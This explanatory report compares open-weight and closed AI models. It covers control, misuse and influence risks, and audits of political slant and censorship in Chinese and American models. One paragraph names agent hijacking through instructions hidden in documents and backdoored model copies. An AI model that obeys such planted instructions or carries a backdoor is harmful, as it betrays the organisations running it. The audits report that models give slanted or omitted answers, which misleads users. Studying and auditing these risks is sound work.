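# Security and influence risks of open-weight AI models compared with closed API access

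## What changes when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to the developer's servers. The models behind ChatGPT are closed. Most of the capable open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

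Publishing a model's weights raises two questions. The first is whether the model carries its developer's values, or a state's interests, into the products that others build on it. In the foreword to a joint report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US congressional committee argue that a company adopting a model also adopts its trainers' priorities and assumptions. The second question is what security society loses when anyone can remove a model's safeguards and nobody can recall the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the open release of models with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

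Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have already used Chinese open-weight models for work such as customer assistance and coding (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

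A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code that applies them to an input. The weights are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Pretraining is the most expensive stage. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would cost around $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently but is not yet a good assistant.

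In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This determines the model's tone, how it handles contested subjects, and its refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Refusals are the main example of a model-level safeguard, meaning one that is stored in the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a limited set of examples. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. They can also alter the model without new data. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 review of open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists quantisation (storing the weights with less precision), pruning (deleting some of them) and merging several models into one.

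A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's messages, for instance to give the model a role or forbid a subject. It changes the model's answers without changing its weights. Classifiers that screen requests and answers, account checks, and monitoring are also separate from the weights. These are all system-level safeguards, and they work only where the host runs them.

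A download includes the refusals and any slant the model learned in training, but the system prompt and filters stay on the operator's servers. This matters when interpreting tests of a chatbot. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that content filters can skew a user's impression of the underlying model. If a website will not discuss a topic, it may be running a filter, or its model may have learned to avoid the topic. The downloaded model will show the same avoidance only if it was learned.

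### Open weights are not open source

Most downloadable models do not fully qualify as "open source", though people often call them that. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a standard under which an open-source model must have openly available weights and code, adequate documentation of its training data, and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. For most prominent models, developers release the weights and enough code to run them but keep the training code and data private.

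This gap is a serious problem for assessing influence. Outsiders who have the weights can put thousands of questions to a model, examine its internal workings and measure a slant. But they cannot trace the slant to its source from the weights alone, because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, this requires comparing the model's biases with those of its training data. They also cannot rebuild the model from scratch with the suspect material left out.

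The missing data matter much less for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Licences do not reliably prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence expressly forbade it.

### Four ways of using a model

"Open" and "closed" describe what the developer has published. Who controls a model in use also depends on how people access it, because users can also reach an open-weight model through an API run by its developer or another company. The table shows who holds each power under four arrangements.

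| Power | Closed model, developer's API | Open-weight model, developer's API | Open-weight model, third-party host | Open-weight model, self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights | Developer | Anyone, in the published copy | Anyone, in the published copy | User, and anyone else with a copy |
| Alter the weights | Developer; users only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Developer, for the copy it serves; anyone, for their own | Host, for the copy it serves; anyone, for their own | User |
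| Log requests | Developer | Developer | Host | User |
| Apply system-level safeguards | Developer | Developer | Host | User, if it chooses to |
| Push updates | Developer | Developer | Host | Nobody; the user decides what to install |
| Withdraw access | Developer | Developer, from its own service only | Host, from its own service only | Nobody, once the user has the weights |

A company that builds a product on any of these can add its own filters and keep its own logs, so the table shows the minimum number of parties involved. A user who self-hosts may own the computers or rent them from a cloud company. The cloud company can end the rental, but the user can then take the weights elsewhere.

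Customers who send requests to the developer of an open-weight model have hardly any of the control that people associate with open weights. The developer sees the requests, runs the filters and can replace the model overnight. The main advantage over a closed model is that customers can switch to another host that offers the same weights. Many users will still choose the developer's service because running a large model is expensive. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the processors needed for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, at $256,000, excluding servers. But small models derived from its sister model, R1, could run on a personal computer.

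When a closed provider finds a flaw in its model, it can correct it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which does not help users who don't install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But a closed provider can also change its model for everyone without notice, or retire it. Miller and colleagues note that when developers retire old versions, nobody can replicate the research that relied on them.

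Developers can move a model from left to right across the table, but not back. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered API access, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, offer this as an example of staged release. Staging gives developers time for testing, but it doesn't let them regain control once the weights are published.

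### Three kinds of risk

Discussions of open-weight models tend to run together three risks that differ in who causes the harm and who suffers it.

Developer influence is harm that a model's developer causes to its users. It can take the form of embedded bias or steering. Embedded bias is a consistent slant that comes from training, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering is the deliberate shaping of outputs to serve the interests of whoever trains or operates the model. A developer that runs the service can also rewrite the system prompt, read the logs or close a user's account.

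A newspaper might want a DeepSeek model to summarise its reporters' confidential notes and draft background paragraphs on Chinese politics. If it uses DeepSeek's API, the notes come under DeepSeek's control and may be sent to China, where the government could gain access to them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judge that running the model locally or with a trusted host greatly reduces this risk. Installing the model on the newspaper's own servers would keep the notes in-house, but it would not remove any slant from the background paragraphs, because the weights are the same. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that Chinese content rules shape a model from the collection of training data through to fine-tuning. The newspaper could try to train the slant out, which a closed model would hardly allow, but it would first have to notice the slant and decide to act.

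Official views differ on whether such a slant reaches the readers of a finished product. The House chairmen hold that a renamed and adapted model still carries the original's training and behaviour. Two years earlier, when Washington hoped that American open models would spread democratic values, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* cautioned that applications built on open weights would not necessarily preserve those values. By the same reasoning, applications built on Chinese models may not preserve their slant.

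The second risk is that outsiders attack the organisation that runs the model. An attacker might hide instructions in a document to take over a tool-using model that reads it (agent hijacking), or might distribute a copy of the model with a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The table's row on system-level safeguards is the important one here. An organisation that hosts its own model has to supply these safeguards itself and may do it badly, but its security staff can examine the weights and test them with the tools an attacker would use. API customers leave much of the work to the provider but face other risks. Solaiman and colleagues mention stolen API keys and leaks of sensitive inputs.

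Misuse is the third, in which users harm other people, most of whom had no say in the model's release or hosting. Tse and colleagues name three controls that an earlier framework for frontier models relied on: checks on who the users are, restrictions on what goes into and comes out of the API, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. All three require users to reach the model through the developer. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. That is probably right, but NTIA also concluded from the episode that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

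Self-hosting complicates policy because it has opposite effects on influence and misuse. It lets both newspapers and criminals escape the developer's monitoring. A claim that open weights are "safer" or "more dangerous" therefore means little unless readers know which of the three risks it refers to. Some authors would add a fourth risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

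### Marginal risk

That someone could misuse an open-weight model does not show that its release did any harm, since the same person might have used a closed model or a search engine. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and ordinary tools already make possible. Put as a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The term entered the debate over open weights through a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or to older technology. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in February 2024. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence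 of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven misuse studies and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they stressed that this did not make those studies wrong. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and there was plenty of documented harm. These judgements apply to the models of early 2024. The one on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best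 tools, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as capabilities grew.

The US government adopted the concept a few months later. President Biden had ordered a review of powerful models with widely available weights, which NTIA published in July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights, greater than the risk from other technologies and less powerful AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. On that basis, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor, among other things, how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It also said that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to publish another.

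The concept has remained in use since that review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents it as one approach to assessing open-weight models, and developers now use it in their release decisions. Its weak point is the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers measuring against different baselines, some of which shift as competitors release new models, and warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which total risk rises unnoticed. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 3 per cent over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by about a third. Open weights make the problem worse because a developer cannot remove a model from the baseline once people have copies. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as each release.

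## How a developer's values and a state's interests get into a model

Values and interests can enter a model in four ways. Pretraining text presents some views far more often than others, and post-training rewards some answers over others. Laws can require developers to favour or suppress certain content. The host can also add its own instructions and filters to the finished model.

Law works through the other three routes, because developers comply with it by selecting training data, by post-training or by filtering.

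| Route | Who shapes it | Where the effect sits | Included in a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Everyone who publishes online, and the developer who selects from it | Weights | Yes |
| Post-training | Developer, and anyone who fine-tunes the model later | Weights | Yes |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and government buyers | Weights or host's servers, depending on how the developer complies | Only what the developer trained in |
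| System prompts, filters and reference documents | Host | Host's servers | No |

### What the training text contains and omits

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the open web, so a model learns most from material that is plentiful and free to copy. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this favours governments that control the media. These governments can spread one message through many outlets and censor criticism of it. State-owned outlets are also under less financial pressure and often leave their articles free to read. Independent newspapers increasingly make theirs harder to copy, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to keep their work out of training data.

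*Nature* published the paper in May 2026. It consists of six studies, five of them about China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so the team started with CulturaX, a public collection of web text that includes almost 190 million Chinese-language documents. The team compared these documents with two sets of what it calls state-coordinated media: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The team counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that copying was likely.

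In the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, more than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the subject. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The team ran the same kind of text matching with Chinese Wikipedia and found a twelfth as many matches.

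A developer could not remove this material by excluding government websites, because only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other parts of the internet.

The second study looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on the same material. The team picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and asked it to continue. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced the rest exactly or almost exactly for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. They did no better on common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so these rates don't show how much of it came from state-coordinated media, but they make it likely that some did.

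To test whether state text in the training data changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same period, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then gave all the versions the same English-language training in how to answer questions. Finally, they asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's answer.

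After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but less so. Part of the shift seems to come from Chinese-language writing being kinder to China on average, but scripted news had an effect beyond that.

Training on scripted articles changed the model's answers a good deal. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model said yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country with a system that "fully reflects people's democracy". The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, with Korean showing less of it than Japanese. It also appeared in English.

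The experiment shows that state media can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a commercial model. The state text came last in the retrained models' training, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. The team also used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model.

### Signs of the same influence in closed American models

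Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on a closed model, so the team tested a prediction instead. If a model's favourable view of the Chinese government came mainly from Chinese text, its answers should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each was originally in.

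Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, which is no different from guessing. The team then used language models as judges to test more questions and models. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Each company's larger model had the wider gap. For several models, answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese.

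Researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, so the fifth study used real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. It again found the gap between the languages. Half of the Chinese-language political requests in the ChatGPT collection were for help producing text such as school essays and work documents, and a slant in such a document can reach readers who never used the chatbot.

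The sixth study looked beyond China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. The team chose them because one government's media policy should have a large effect on the text available in such a language. They gave four models 6,051 prompts in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between the languages, or the English answers were slightly more favourable.

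This last result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and developers may put less work into post-training for some of their languages. The team ruled out a few simple explanations. For instance, the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, and it persisted when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the point of comparison. All the audits measure how favourable one answer is relative to another, so they cannot establish which is more accurate.

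Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state media control best explains the results of all six. That is a reasonable reading for China, where they found state media text in public data and traces of it in commercial models, and showed that it can change answers. For the other countries, their only evidence comes from the models' answers.

The original audits are also old. The team ran them between November 2023 and February 2025 on models that have since been replaced, so they repeated several tests on models that were current when the paper came out.

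*Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports the same result for China in nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The cross-national pattern also recurred. Messing, one of the co-authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and favourable answers in its own language.

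The new figures are not strictly comparable with the old ones, because the team left out of the reruns any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original paper counted refusals. *Cross-National Audit* reports a refusal rate of 33.6 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, so for some models the reruns omit a large part of the relevant behaviour.

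Messing also reports that newer models complete state-media phrases at much higher rates than older ones did. Larger models generally memorise more, but *Memorization Evidence* lists changes in method that could explain some of the increase. The team told the new models to continue the text without commentary, allowed them longer answers, and searched the whole answer for the missing words.

A buyer therefore cannot avoid Chinese state influence just by choosing a closed American model. Beijing does not regulate how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models, but both companies train on web data that includes material from the Chinese state. In the terms used earlier, this is embedded bias rather than steering. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, points out that the research does not show deliberate manipulation of any American developer. Waight and colleagues think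 the influence has so far been indirect and unintended, but they worry that governments will now see a reason to publish with AI training in mind.

The influence is much stronger in models that Chinese companies train. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the prompts. Comparing a model's answers across languages can hide this slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only a small gap between Chinese and English in the reruns, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In *Cross-Model Audit*, which compared models within each language, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. American and Chinese developers can draw on the same web, so the difference probably comes largely from how Chinese developers select data, from post-training and from the law.

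### Which answers post-training rewards

Developers post-train a model on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on judgements of which answers are better (preference training). The people who supply both follow the developer's guidelines, and developers increasingly use other models for this work. Any view reflected in the guidelines or in those models' output can become the default of the model being trained.

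Few developers publish their training data. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute that released the pretraining and post-training data of its Olmo 3 models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used this data to measure how political content changes from one training stage to the next. They also studied the pretraining data of the Falcon 2 and Pythia models. They used language models to classify large samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

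Most of the text was neutral. On average, 5.4 per cent of the documents in the pretraining data leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5 per cent in the post-training data. But the political documents in the post-training data were more skewed to the left. The four pretraining datasets had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, while Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data had 6.3 and its preference data had 4.5. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier was more likely to mislabel a left-leaning document as neutral than to do the same with a right-leaning one.

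Ceron and colleagues tested whether the models' answers followed the training data by giving them 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. The statements covered eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. The models' answers mostly matched positions associated with the left, and they tended to be clearest on the issues where the training documents also expressed the clearest positions. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The base version of Olmo 3, before any post-training, leaned the same way as the finished model.

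This suggests that post-training mostly strengthens a slant that is already present, and that a developer can publish a left-leaning model without intending to. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on eight issues and the pretraining datasets are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's views would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Unlike Waight and colleagues, Ceron and colleagues did not alter the data to see whether the model changed. They could follow only one model, Olmo 3, through all its training stages, and base models answer questions about political issues inconsistently.

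A model can inherit a slant from the web, but a developer can also choose one. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately shifted models' political leanings, though only slightly. A developer with a political aim or a legal duty can use the same methods with far more data.

### What the law requires of developers

China regulates the content of AI services directly. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a set of official virtues that the Communist Party promotes, and bans illegal content, such as content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The earlier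 *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* went further and would have required generated content itself to reflect these values and exclude anything that might disrupt the economic or social order.

A provider could meet some of these duties with a filter, but several articles apply to training. Under Article 7, providers must use data from lawful sources and improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 8 requires clear rules, training and spot checks for the people who label data by hand. If a provider discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment under Article 17. Inspectors can ask any provider to explain where its training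 data came from and how staff labelled it.

Under Article 2, the measures do not cover companies and research institutions that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. The measures therefore do not directly govern weights that someone downloads and runs in Germany, or an American host that serves a Chinese model only to American customers. A Chinese company could in principle publish an unrestricted model and add the required restrictions only to its service in China, but it would then have to maintain two versions or rely on filters to catch prohibited output. Training the restrictions into a single model is simpler, and foreign users who download that model get the restrictions too.

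The same rules apply to foreign companies that want to serve the Chinese public. If a service from abroad does not comply, Article 20 lets the authorities use technical measures against it.

The United States mainly uses its purchasing power. The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract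 and have to pay for removing the model.

The order presents this as a defence of accuracy and cites, among other examples, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it defines broadly enough to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that wants federal business therefore has a reason to consider how its model discusses these subjects. Here too a state's interest enters a model, but through the government's own contracts rather than a rule for the whole public.

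Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so the government's purchasing terms could affect other customers. Trump's executive order on "woke" AI states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, but at the signing he urged "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The Brennan Center (2025), a US law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

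The pressure on vendors will depend on enforcement. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report biased answers. Hickok (2026) criticised these rules for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts.

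The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a stricter clause. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June 2026 draft required contractors to "ensure" that their models were unbiased, whereas a March version had asked only for commercial efforts. The draft also let the government test a model without warning, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose in advance. It no longer named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma.

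GSA changed its proposal again in response to comments. It then issued the revised version ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and the new language took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its buyers its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

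The American rules might not catch the influence that Waight and colleagues describe. The order prohibits developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, but nobody at an American company chose to make its model more favourable to Xi Jinping in Chinese. The order's requirement for truthful answers might cover such a slant, but an agency would have to look for it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) mentions that agencies will sometimes need to compare a model's performance in several languages, which is the kind of test that would reveal the slant.

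The requirements leave a larger gap for open-weight models. They apply to models that an agency procures, and OMB exempts those that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence. OMB advises agencies to check such models before use, but an agency has no vendor to question or contract to end.

### What the host adds

Besides writing system prompts and running filters, a host can give the model documents to use when it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If those documents come from a web search, state-coordinated articles may influence the model's answer even if they were not in its training data.

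A host can change these additions in minutes, without retraining the model. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic.

A host can also fine-tune the copy it serves. Customers may believe they are using a well-known open-weight model when they are using a derivative with a different slant.

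OMB allows agencies that want more than the minimum to ask a vendor about its system prompts, the kinds of output its filters restrict, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. They can also ask a reseller or other intermediary to disclose the classifiers, prompts, filters and fine-tuning it has added. OMB warns that vendors further from the original developer will generally know less. For example, an American company that sells a service built on a Chinese open-weight model could fully describe its own filters but still be unable to explain why the model avoids a subject.

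Customers of an open-weight model can check which behavior the model learned in training and which the host added, without relying on the vendor's account. They can run the published weights themselves, with no system prompt or filter, and compare the answers with those from the hosted service. Customers of a closed model cannot make this comparison because they can only use the model through its provider's prompts and filters.

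## What audits have found about political bias and censorship in released models

An audit of political bias puts the same questions to several models and compares the answers. Auditors choose questions on contested subjects, often in more than one language, and may ask each one many times because a model's answers vary. People or other language models then grade the answers against a written rubric. Most political questions have no agreed neutral answer, so auditors usually judge a model relative to other models. Some also add control questions to check that a model avoids a subject because the subject is political and not for some other reason. For example, the AI company CTGT paired each of 152 questions about China with a similar one that did not mention China, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

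### What an audit can detect

Refusals are the easiest fault to count. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". The results matched the judgments of human and model graders more than 90 per cent of the time.

An auditor needs a reference answer to find a false statement. Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Omissions are harder to find because the auditor has to know what a full answer would have contained. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship in China, described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law and omitted the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

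Slanted framing is the hardest to measure. A sentence about a speech leaves a different impression if it ends with the speaker's controversial claims than if it ends with the applause, even when the facts are the same. Graders can disagree about such cases and may be biased themselves. For example, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and relied partly on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to score the answers, although people also annotated them.

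An audit that counts only refusals can miss the faults that matter most, because readers can see a refusal and look elsewhere but get no warning of an omission or a slanted phrase.

### Why auditors run the weights themselves

The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Taiwan in English. The chatbot wrote a 662-word answer that described Taiwan as independent in practice. Seconds later, a suggestion to talk about something else replaced the answer. Since the model had already answered, a separate filter almost certainly deleted the text, and anyone running the downloaded weights without that filter would have kept it.

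Auditors can therefore keep such filters out of a test by running the weights themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, works this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using an API, which they warned might give different results. They did use the developer's recommended settings, including its system prompt, so even a local test can include some of the developer's later choices.

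The China Media Project tested DeepSeek R1 on its own computers, on servers run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in DeepSeek's app, and found propaganda tactics in all three. The full R1 was too big for the group's computers, so it ran a smaller version there, and any difference between those results and the others could have come from the change of model. Still, a filter in the app cannot explain the slanted answers from the local copy, which never contacted DeepSeek.

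A local test doesn't show which stage of training produced a slant. Closed models also can't be tested locally, so when an auditor compares a downloaded Chinese model with GPT-5, the GPT-5 results include whatever OpenAI's servers add.

### Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Among other things, CAISI tested whether the models repeated claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, this test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives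 as the American models.

The rates behind this ratio were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for V3.1, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the difference.

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI "dominates". This is a reason to seek independent confirmation, but not to dismiss the result. The test was also built from Beijing's narratives, so it cannot detect a slant towards Washington, and the American models' low scores do not show that they are neutral in general.

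Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. It compared the model with GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and two versions of DeepSeek R1. Each model's score was the average percentage of Party talking points it agreed with when answering a question. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

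A company that tested Kimi only in English would therefore have missed most of the slant that its Chinese-speaking customers might see. Other tests have found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost the same as those in Mandarin. That test was much smaller and covered chatbots, which may have filters that work in every language.

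CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its July assessment of GLM-5.2, both newer Chinese models, include no results on political narratives.

### Refusals, false answers and missing words

Pan and Xu provide a check on CAISI from outside government. They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question to nine models, in 100 separate conversations where possible. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and the others were two versions of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

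In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The accuracy results were less clear-cut. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the figure for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 per cent, within the 6 to 10 per cent range of the models from outside China.

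Pan and Xu then tested other explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter more than the model's country of origin. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between countries. If the gap arose because the Chinese models were less capable, they should also do badly on less sensitive questions, but the gap shrank considerably on 30 such questions. These results make deliberate restriction the most likely explanation, although Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the gap.

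The study is a limited guide to current open-weight models because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and most of the models date from that year. They also used APIs, so some refusals may have come from filters rather than the models themselves. Still, they give an example of censorship affecting ordinary use. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

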